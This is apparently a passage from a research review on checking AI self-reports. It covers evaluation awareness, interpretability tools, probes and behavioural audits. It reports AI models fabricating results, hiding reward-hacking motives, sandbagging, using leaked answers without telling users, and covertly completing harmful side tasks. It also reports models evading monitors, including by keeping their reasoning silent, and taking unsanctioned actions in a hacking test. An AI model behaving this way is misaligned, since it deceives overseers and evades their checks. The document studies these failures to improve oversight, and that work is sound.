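NLAs can also help check what a model knows. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's author, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. In another test, they gave the model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained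 phrases such as "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to use this test to compare versions of the method.

### The validation on Claude Opus 4.6

The most relevant evidence for the running example comes from tests of whether NLAs can detect unverbalized evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and used the NLA to describe the activation at each one. They used another model to judge whether each description indicated awareness of being tested, and counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The judge model agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

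They applied this to 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its capabilities. The NLA measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of them, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in any transcript. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), which they took as the approximate noise floor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and below 1% on real conversations from Claude's website.

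The noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 coding transcripts. Two of them were flagged, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores just above 5% may not differ from ordinary coding. However, both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA's output reflected that subject, and the judge counted it as awareness.

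Since nobody can observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure moved in the expected direction when they changed the conditions. Steering the model toward the concept of a test raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

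The exception was a scenario that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. There, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test. The 50 sampled tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long and probably missed the short passages that mentioned a test. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to those passages did not mention one. The method can therefore miss test awareness that the model states openly.

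Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. First, a model that answers a follow-up question can look back over the whole text and combine clues it had not connected while working, whereas the verbalizer receives a single activation from that time. Second, the model may not answer honestly, but the verbalizer is trained to put as much of the activation as it can into words, so it may report a suspicion that the model would conceal. They describe both advantages as plausible but unproven, and they concede that the verbalizer might also make inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

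The measure is relative and uncalibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time. The rule that one description in 50 is enough to count is arbitrary, and sampling 100 tokens instead would raise the rate without any change in the model. The measure can support a claim that one evaluation arouses more suspicion than another. It gives much weaker support to a claim that the model recognized the test in a particular transcript, which is what the evaluator in the office scenario wants to know.

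### Activation oracles and the search for hidden motives

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The checker inserts a model's activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, whether the model is aware of being evaluated. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's instructions and guessing the text around an activation. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

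Asking an oracle has some of the same problems as asking the model, because a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and the oracles confidently invented explanations. An NLA's unprompted mention of a test is therefore better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about tests.

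Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how much NLAs help an investigator who does not know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. It was first trained on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. The training produced odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to find their common cause.

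Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped, but more than four out of five investigations still missed a motive that was definitely there, so an outsider can't treat an audit that finds nothing as good evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Agents that could search the pretraining data, which contained the made-up documents, did well without the NLA and did no better with it.

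### Invented details and missing causes

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method. They could measure errors only in claims about the text, which anyone can check, so nobody knows how often claims about what the model was thinking are wrong.

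Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective doesn't optimize for accurate descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a misleading nickname can still identify the right person.

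Some experimental results support them. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on two of their tests worsened late in training even as reconstruction kept improving. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that invented claims became more common during training, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate in Claude models. Lek and colleagues slowed this growth in three families of open models by changing the objective so that a description has to fit a range of possible activations instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. This made checkable claims more accurate, but the descriptions became vague when they used the reward throughout training. Neither result shows that claims about the model's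 thinking became more accurate.

Descriptions of activations rarely explain why a model did something, which matters when checking self-reports such as "your opinion didn't affect my answer". In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood put two open models under social pressure, such as by telling them which option most people had chosen, and trained simple classifiers on the natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions. On one set of survey questions, the classifiers predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814 and the model's answer with 0.992, but whether the pressure had changed the answer with only 0.601. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher, so at least some of the information missing from the descriptions was present in the activations.

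Sood suspects that training never rewarded the verbalizer for reporting whether the pressure had worked. Adding a true sentence about this improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one. Sood also tested the common practice of having a language model grade the descriptions. He planted a telltale word in every description from a trial where the pressure had worked, so the grader should have picked the right description from every pair. It did so in only 43.0% of pairs for one model and 70.5% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. When such a grader finds nothing in a description, it may have missed information that is there.

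Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar gap in everyday behavior. They gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a change to the prompt would alter what the model did. Also giving the agent NLAs, activation oracles or another tool that reads activations did not improve its predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted quirks, so success in those tests may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally.

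### The choice of layer and token

A check can fail because it reads the wrong layer. In the hidden-motive experiment, the output of an NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model biases as a general concept. The output of NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not the general concept. Bazzani and Mossing found that a single NLA revealed some secret words more reliably when given activations from layers earlier than the one it was trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once did better on those words.

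Results also depend on which tokens' activations are read. Secret words showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, while signs of fabrication appeared throughout the invented passage. Reading every token would remove the need to choose, but an NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider reading every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. To save work, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text. This helped detect fabrications, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but made the secret words harder to find.

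Linear probes take little enough compute to run on every token, which creates many more chances both to detect a real signal and to raise a false alarm.

### Probes on new models and tasks

Devbunova's probe for evaluation awareness flagged 98.8% of benchmark questions and no ordinary messages when tested on prompts like those in its training data. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format. When Devbunova had ordinary messages rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests, and it missed every test prompt written in a conversational style. Training on data that mixed formats and purposes reduced the error rate on the rewritten messages to 7.2%. Even then, the probe classed every prompt from two standard safety benchmarks as ordinary use, so it would be little help with a safety scenario.

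The wording of the prompts used to train a probe can affect its results more than the model under study does. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in how well deception probes performed. They recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that probes built from different prompts rank models differently by evaluation awareness, so a regulator comparing two models could get opposite answers from two reasonable probes.

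The UK AI Security Institute tried probes under more adversarial conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a second team had to find those two. The second team's probes were trained to distinguish activations after a model was told to play an honest character from activations after it was told to play a dishonest one.

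The results differed from model to model:

- Cedar underperformed on many tasks. Its deception scores were high on most of them, and fell when the researchers supplied the password.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its probes gave no higher scores when it was underperforming than when it had the password.
- Baobab was harmless, but the first team had trained it to overuse double negatives, and these set off the probes.
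- Maple was also harmless. Its scores looked high next to a small sample of ordinary conversations, but not next to a larger and more varied one.

The probes were right about Cedar, but the second team didn't trust them enough to act on their results. It relied mainly on the models' visible behavior, classified only one of the five models correctly in the first round, and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit for release. Taylor and colleagues say that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have made the team more confident, though hardly certain. The team did catch one probe failure in advance. It told each model to underperform and checked whether the probe scores rose. Oak's did not, so the team set Oak's probes aside.

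These failures happened even though the rules barred the first team from training its models against probes. A developer might also train a model, on purpose or by accident, in ways that defeat any of these tools.

### No ground truth for beliefs or feelings

Measuring how often a check errs requires knowing the right answer, which for beliefs requires a definition of belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if its input contains clear evidence for the statement, if it asserts the statement once researchers remove an incentive to deny it, or if it could not have done well in training without learning it.

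These conditions work for a planted goal or a well-known fact, but not for a passing suspicion. Few test scenarios are labeled as tests, a neutral question about tests introduces the idea of being tested, and a model's training doesn't determine how it interpreted one particular document. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a more basic objection to probes, Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that existing lie-detection probes generalize poorly and are unlikely to measure what a model believes.

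None of the three conditions helps check reports of feelings. A probe for happiness learns from texts or situations that people have labeled happy. If the probe gives a positive result when a model says it is happy, both the result and the claim may reflect the concept of happiness, and no experiment has shown how to distinguish that concept from a feeling.

### What a flag is worth

Even a check with known error rates can mislead if the state it detects is rare. Suppose a model hides its awareness of being tested in 5% of 10,000 transcripts, and a check flags 95% of these transcripts and 5% of the rest. The check correctly flags 475 of the 500 transcripts with hidden awareness, but it also flags 475 of the other 9,500, so half of its flags are wrong.

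In general, if a share π of transcripts hide the state, the check catches a share *r* of them, and it raises false alarms on a share *f* of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The table applies this to 10,000 transcripts. The second row uses the rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured for the two identical denials.

| Transcripts that hide the state | Caught | False alarms | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
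|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 5% | 94% | 3% | 470 | 285 | 62% |
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |

AUROC doesn't account for how often models lie, so if lies are rare, most of the flags from a check with an AUROC of 0.99 can still be wrong. A flag is a reason to look more closely at a transcript, but it is rarely enough to show that the model lied.

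The absence of a flag can be much stronger evidence than a model's denial. In the first row, only 25 of the 9,050 unflagged transcripts hide the state. If the chance that the model noticed the test starts at 50%, the absence of a flag lowers it to 5%, whereas the denial in the earlier concept-injection example lowered a 50% chance only to about 44%.

That calculation depends on the 95% catch rate, which is the hardest number to establish. Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running a check on ordinary conversations, where awareness of a test should be rare. To measure the catch rate, they need transcripts in which they know the model noticed a test and didn't say so. So far they have had to use planted states or models trained for the purpose. The blackmail scenario also shows that an NLA can miss test awareness even when the model states it openly.

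A second check would help if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 451 of the right flags and only 24 of the wrong ones among the 950 flagged transcripts in the first row. Two probes with similar training data would do much worse, because the same odd format could cause both to err.

### Procedures for validating a self-report

Barez and colleagues propose four ways to validate a self-report, which combine different kinds of evidence.

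1. Intervene on the cause that the model names. If the model says a certain fact led to its answer, changing or suppressing its internal representation of that fact should change the answer.
2. Compare the report with several other tools. Probes and steering, for instance, should agree with what the model says it used.
3. Reword the question and sample the answer again. The report should stay the same when only the phrasing changes.
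4. Compare the model's confidence in its report with how often such reports match its internals.

In the office scenario, an evaluator could do the third of these through an ordinary chat window. The others need the model's activations, or at least results from someone who has them. Consistent answers are the weakest evidence of the four, because a model that has learned to deny noticing tests may deny it however the evaluator phrases the question.

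Barez and colleagues recommend using self-reports to generate hypotheses and decide what to investigate first. They say self-reports alone cannot establish that something is absent, such as deceptive reasoning or a hidden objective, and are even less reliable when a model has strong incentives to misreport. The model's denial in the office scenario is a claim of absence, and the model may have such an incentive.

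## How much can outsiders learn by testing behavior alone?

Rewording the question is one of several tests that an outsider can run without access to a model's activations. Others compare a self-report with the model's choices, its logs or its written reasoning. These tests are good at catching false reports, but much harder to use to support a report like the denial in the office scenario.

### Asking again and asking differently

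A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In the office scenario, an evaluator can save the finished transcript, add the question "Did you think this was a test?" and generate 100 answers.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 times whether it recognized a particular test, and it answers "no" 70 times and "yes" 30 times. If the model either recognized the test or didn't, at least 30 of the answers are wrong. The share of the less common answer is therefore a minimum error rate, and the evaluator can calculate it without knowing which answer is true. The answers don't set a maximum error rate, because even 100 identical denials could all be false.

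Outsiders can reword a question to measure how much a model's answer depends on the phrasing. The effect can be large. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was far more likely to report an injection when it was given an explanatory document. They knew which answer was right because they had made the injection. An outsider who saw such a jump in a closed model would learn that its answers are sensitive to wording, but not which wording to trust.

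### Predicting its own behavior

A model's description of itself can be accurate just because of, for example, a lucky guess based on how language models usually behave. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues used a second model to control for this. They fine-tuned one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of its reply. They then fine-tuned a different model on records of the first model's behavior to make the same predictions. If the first model's predictions relied only on information that anyone could learn from its behavior, the second model should have been about as accurate.

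The first model usually did better in tests with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. It also kept predicting itself well after the researchers changed its behavior with further fine-tuning. The method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those used in training.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models questions about grammar and word prediction, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the relevant text. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The models were often right about grammar, but the study found no sign that they used their own internal knowledge to answer.

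These results are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues did not, and Song and colleagues compared each model with a near twin, which is harder to outpredict than an unrelated model. For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a model can predict itself better than another model can. If it correctly predicts that it will break a rule when nobody is watching, the prediction is useful even if another model could have made it. But an evaluator can't check a model's denial of a passing suspicion against its later behavior, as they could with a prediction. To trust the denial, they would need evidence that the model has some special access to its own states.

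Neither test works through an ordinary chat window. The first requires fine-tuning and the second requires token probabilities, both of which Charnock and colleagues place at Access Level 2 on their proposed scale.

### Statements made under pressure

Richard Ren and colleagues introduced the MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) benchmark in 2025. The tester first asks about a fact in a setting that gives the model a reason to answer falsely, such as instructions to defend a company's reputation. The tester then asks about the same fact neutrally in separate conversations. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contrary statement under pressure counts as a lie. A model that is mistaken gives the same wrong answer in both settings, so it counts as honest.

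Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results on 904 public MASK prompts. Mythos 5.1 avoided contradicting its stated belief on about 85% of them, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. With this many prompts, the random error is about two percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the decline.

The decline is harder to interpret. Anthropic traces it to instructions that told the model to argue for false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's reasoning labeled the claims false, but the model complied because it rated the harm as low. People would disagree about whether that is lying or writing to order. On a separate automated audit, the same model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it had finished a task.

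MASK also depends on the neutral answer being sincere, so a model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure gets a perfect score. The office scenario may have no neutral setting, because the question itself introduces the idea of a test.

### Checking claims against a log

Checking a model's claims about its own actions doesn't require guessing what it believes. In one chat session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version of the opponent won decisively "in my runs". The model had no tools for running code, so it hadn't done any runs. The transcript alone was enough to refute the claim, though Anthropic's NLA descriptions also indicated that the model was making up the result.

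A log can also show what a report leaves out. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks in which the solution was already somewhere in the files, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. It then checked whether models that used the solution told the user where it came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The sample was too small to distinguish this rate statistically from those of several other Claude models, but a rate that high is a problem for anyone relying on the model's summaries of its own work.

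An outsider could run the same test. If they build the environment and run it on their own machine, they know where the answer is and can record every command. They are in a weaker position if the developer hosts the environment and supplies the log, because they have to trust that the log is complete.

### Reading the chain of thought

A model's written reasoning can refute its denial, as in the office scenario, and can distinguish a lie from a mistake, as in the MASK results. The value of this evidence depends on how much of its reasoning the model needs to write down.

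Anthropic measured how much seeing a model's reasoning helps a monitor with SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which researchers tell a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5.1 completed the side task undetected in about 25% of attempts when the monitor could not see its reasoning and in 16% to 17% when the monitor could, a reduction of about a third. The two rates are not perfectly comparable because the researchers used whichever prompt worked best in each condition.

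The same model, Mythos 5.1, often didn't need to reason in writing to complete a side task. In LinuxArena, a similar test on real Linux machines, the monitor had access to everything the model wrote. The model finished the side task undetected in about 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it. When limited to one short sentence per turn by its instructions, it still completed the side task in about half of its attempts, including those the monitor detected. The most effective prompts included a warning that a reviewer would read everything and a ban on any mention of the side task.

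These figures measure how well a model can hide something when told to, not how often it would do so unprompted. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no long-term strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at following instructions about what to leave out of its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. If so, a chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious would be less reassuring than it was for older models.

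### What welfare interviews can show

Welfare interviews rely on a model's self-reports more than any other evaluation does. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies AI welfare, conducted 259 manual interviews with two intermediate versions of the model and ran automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview summarizes the findings.

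Eleos could establish how Mythos Preview talks. The model readily used the language of experience, usually with a qualification such as "something that functions like" an emotion. When the interviewers asked whether it was conscious, it professed uncertainty, but it usually gave a qualified yes if they pressed it. It was also much less suggestible on these subjects than Claude Opus 4.

Comparing what the model said with what it chose was more informative. Its statements about which tasks it preferred were largely consistent with each other, but among harmless tasks they only weakly predicted its choices. It said it preferred creative and complex tasks, yet didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Anyone who had only interviewed the model would have taken its consistent statements as a sign of real preferences.

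In another self-report, the model said that it did certain tasks only reluctantly, and one version gave corporate positivity-speak as an example. It wrote such text without protest when instructed, but when Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done, it declined many of these tasks, though not other mundane ones. This self-report therefore predicted the model's behavior better than the previous one, although neither result shows that the model felt anything.

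Eleos also found that the model's statements closely reflected the section on Claude's nature in its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The model could plausibly have learned its answers in training rather than by examining itself. The answers could still be true, but interviews can't show how the model arrived at them.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran many more interviews, about 25 on each of 41 questions, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the interviewer. The model's average rating of its situation was 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. Another model scored the consistency of its positions at 7.53 out of 10, where 8 means "essentially the same position". When interviewers tried to lead it toward positive or negative answers, the average ratings differed by only 0.69 points.

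Consistency across interviews is good evidence that a model's answers are stable, but not that they are accurate. A model would be consistent whether it was accurately reporting a stable state or had learned a stable answer. Mythos 5.1 also made the same substantive points as Opus 5 across all the questions. Anthropic doesn't find this surprising, since relatively stable documents such as the constitution may shape these views most directly. If so, a thousand interviews repeatedly measure the effect of the same training.

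In 93.9% of its responses, the model included the caveat that its answers might be positive only because Anthropic had trained it to give them. This caveat is another self-report, so it can't settle whether training explains the positive answers. Anthropic suggests that the caveat may come from training texts that discuss how training can invalidate welfare reports. When researchers showed three instances of the model a draft of the welfare assessment, all three objected to a passage on this point.

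The setting may also affect what a model reports. Asked about its willingness to criticize Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 said it would hedge more because "the audience is also the trainer". *Claude Opus 5*, an essay on an earlier model's welfare assessment, argues that a conversation with Anthropic staff that is obviously a welfare assessment may not bring out what the model would say elsewhere. Interviews by outsiders change the audience, but the model may recognize those as assessments too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found few surprises in the assessment of the next model, Mythos 5.2, as one would expect whether the model was responding to its audience or to being assessed.

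### When a model recognizes the test

The main objection to relying on behavioral tests is that a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. The best experimental evidence is still the o3 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which removing the model's written suspicions that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such suspicions lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

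The starting rates differ, presumably because o3 had voiced a suspicion in the transcripts used for the first comparison but not in those used for the second. If so, removing the suspicion brought the model's behavior almost exactly to the level of runs that never contained one. Inserting it closed only about half the gap, so the written suspicion may not account for the whole difference.

Testing understated o3's covert behavior but did not hide it. An evaluator who saw only the runs in which o3 voiced suspicion that it was being tested would have found covert actions in 13.2% of them, a little over half the rate in the other runs. A low rate is therefore less reassuring than it looks, but testing can still catch a model that breaks rules even when it suspects a test.

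Apollo Research goes further, concluding that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. It wrote this to argue for deeper access, and its evidence doesn't show that awareness is always present. Evaluation awareness may also make a model more reckless in tests than in ordinary use. Anthropic describes transcripts in which Mythos 5.1 apparently thought its environment was fake and complied with a request it thought it was supposed to refuse.

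Outside evaluators don't know how much awareness of being tested changes current models' behavior. Using internal tools, Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behavior, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

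Outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment on a closed model, because it requires editing the model's reasoning. They can run a weaker experiment by writing several versions of the office scenario, some obviously artificial and some closely resembling real work, and comparing how often the model breaks the rule. A difference would suggest that recognizing a test affects the model's behavior, as long as the versions don't also differ in difficulty or temptation. If there is no difference, the model may have recognized every version as a test, or none of them.

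### Can any behavioral test settle the question?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that behavior alone can't identify what a model would do outside the tests. The argument compares two hypotheses, θ and θ′. Each is a complete description of how a model behaves in every possible situation. It makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes a finite set of interactions.
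2. The model's behavior can depend on clues that are more common in tests than in ordinary use, or the reverse.
3. There are two hypotheses that agree on everything the evaluator can observe but differ somewhere else.

The proof is short. Let *h* be a transcript in which the evaluator's inputs are *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, and the model's replies are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. Let *z* be the clue available to the model, and E the evaluation. The probability of the transcript under θ is

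*P*(*h*) = ∫ *P*(*z* | E) ∏ *P*(*oᵢ* | earlier turns) π(*aᵢ* | earlier turns, *oᵢ*, *z*) d*z*,

where π gives the probability of each reply under θ. The evaluator's part of the formula is the same under both hypotheses. By the third assumption, the model's part is the same too. Every transcript is therefore equally likely under θ and θ′, and no rule for judging transcripts can tell them apart. Running the same test a million more times doesn't help.

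The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If two hypotheses agree on everything the evaluator can see, the evaluator can't tell them apart. The same is true of any product that engineers test on a finite set of cases. The theorem rules out certainty but doesn't establish how likely θ′ is, which a regulator would want to know. Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the theorem isn't a universal impossibility result and that behavioral tests remain informative.

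The paper's examples also show how a better test can help. In a simulated grid, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but only half of the layouts in ordinary use do. In testing, the failure rate was 0.009% for a safe agent and 0.008% for an agent that takes shortcuts when the guardrails are missing. In ordinary use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.381%. A tester who had included a few layouts without guardrails would have found this difference quickly.

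In the second example, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced ordinary use. The model did this perfectly on new prompts, but the switch stopped working when the announcements were reworded. It then output "refuse" in 458 of 1,440 cases meant as evaluations and 501 of 1,440 meant as ordinary use. Across both sets, it output "comply" only once and something else in the remaining cases. The experiment shows that a model can have such a switch and that simple rewording can expose a crude one, though a more capable model might recognize a test however it was phrased.

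A further result in the paper is more useful to test designers. Let *I* be the amount of information that the model's clues carry about whether it is in a test, and let *V* be the largest difference between tests and ordinary use in the probability of any kind of behavior. If tests and ordinary use are equally likely, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

The harder it is for a model to distinguish tests from ordinary use, the less its behavior can depend on whether it is being tested. The table applies the formula to a single yes-or-no clue that is equally accurate during tests and in ordinary use.

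| How often the clue is right | Information *I*, in nats | Largest possible difference *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 10 percentage points |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86 percentage points |

A realistic test can limit how much a model's behavior differs between tests and real use, even if the model is trying to behave well only in tests. But this limit is too loose for rare, serious behavior. The evaluator could guarantee a difference below 0.1 percentage points only if the model's clues for telling tests from real use were right no more than about 50.05% of the time. The evaluator would also have to consider every clue the model might use, including those no human would notice.

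A model could in theory evade even a perfectly realistic test by misbehaving too rarely for a small sample to catch. If an evaluator checks 3,000 random interactions and finds no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Current models seem bad at deliberately acting at such low rates. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time, without giving it a source of randomness or a method, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts.

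The theorem applies even more strongly to the denial in the office scenario. A model that noticed the test and one that didn't can produce the same transcript and the same denial, and making the scenario more realistic doesn't reveal which one the evaluator has. Behavioral tests can detect awareness only if it changes what the model writes or does.

### A comparison of teams with different access

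In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues compared auditors with different levels of access. They trained a Claude model to exploit biases in reward models, the same hidden motive that researchers later used to test NLAs. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

All three teams with the weights and training data found the model's hidden motive, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This result is only weak evidence for the value of white-box access, though it is often taken as support for it. There was only one black-box team, and the other teams had the training data as well as the weights. The data may have mattered more than the weights. In the later NLA experiments, agents that could search the training data did well without any tool for reading activations.

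Marks and colleagues also found a behavioral attack that worked. A language model can continue either side of a conversation, and when the researchers had it write as the user, it revealed information that it withheld as the assistant. To try this, an outsider needs unusual control over the format of the conversation, which developers can take away. For Claude Opus 4.6 and newer models, Anthropic no longer generally lets outsiders write the beginning of a reply for the model to complete.

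### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers who can't inspect a closed model's weights often study an open model instead, which works well for checking a behavioral test. An outsider can plant a known state in several open models, ask each one about it, and measure how often the test catches a false answer. There is little reason to rely on the test with a closed model if it misses most false answers. Catching them all is encouraging, but the closed model may be better at hiding its state or may represent it differently.

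An open model can also show that a problem is possible, as Santos-Grueiro's fine-tuned Llama does, but not how common it is in another company's model, because even closely related models from one developer differ too much. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 make the same points in welfare interviews, but their MASK scores are about ten percentage points apart. When they had to choose between being more helpful and an improvement in their own circumstances, Mythos 5.1 chose the improvement in 25% of cases and Opus 5 in 41%.

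Inferences from open models to closed ones are weakest for self-reports, because post-training affects self-reports so strongly. Macar and colleagues found that false reports of injected thoughts nearly disappeared during one stage of OLMo's training. Outsiders rarely know the details of the equivalent stage in a closed model, so they can't tell whether an open model's tendency to deny internal states resembles the closed model's or results from different training.

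### Where behavioral tests are strongest

Behavioral tests need no tools for reading activations, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a self-report. Such tests can also uncover serious problems that the developer has not reported. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described how Mythos 5 had behaved in a hacking exercise with a simulated target and a live internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. If Mythos 5 had said that it always stays within the limits of its task, those runs would have refuted the claim, whatever the model believed.

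Other evaluators can repeat a behavioral test if they reach the same model. But when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 block a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer instead. Evaluators who use the public product could attribute Opus 4.8's statements to Fable 5.1, so they need the developer to identify which model wrote each reply.

Outside tests are also less independent than they may appear. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, it had access to the model with visible reasoning for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Evaluators who write and run their own tests depend less on the developer,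 but they usually have to send their prompts to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them and train a later model to pass.

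## What does it prove when a laboratory runs the internal checks and outsiders audit the results?

A developer has access to its model's activations, which outsiders lack. It can record them while the model works through the office scenario, compare them with the model's later denial, and publish the results. Anthropic has reported such comparisons in several system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. But Anthropic also chose the transcripts, tools and figures in those reports, so outsiders who want to rely on the results have to check those choices too.

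### Tests that Claude Mythos Preview recognized silently

For its April 2026 card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in automated behavioral audits, in which an AI system simulates the people and situations the model deals with. A language model first removed transcripts whose setup mentioned testing. An NLA's verbalizer then described the activation at the colon after "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its upcoming reply. Anthropic graded each description for signs that the model thought it was being tested.

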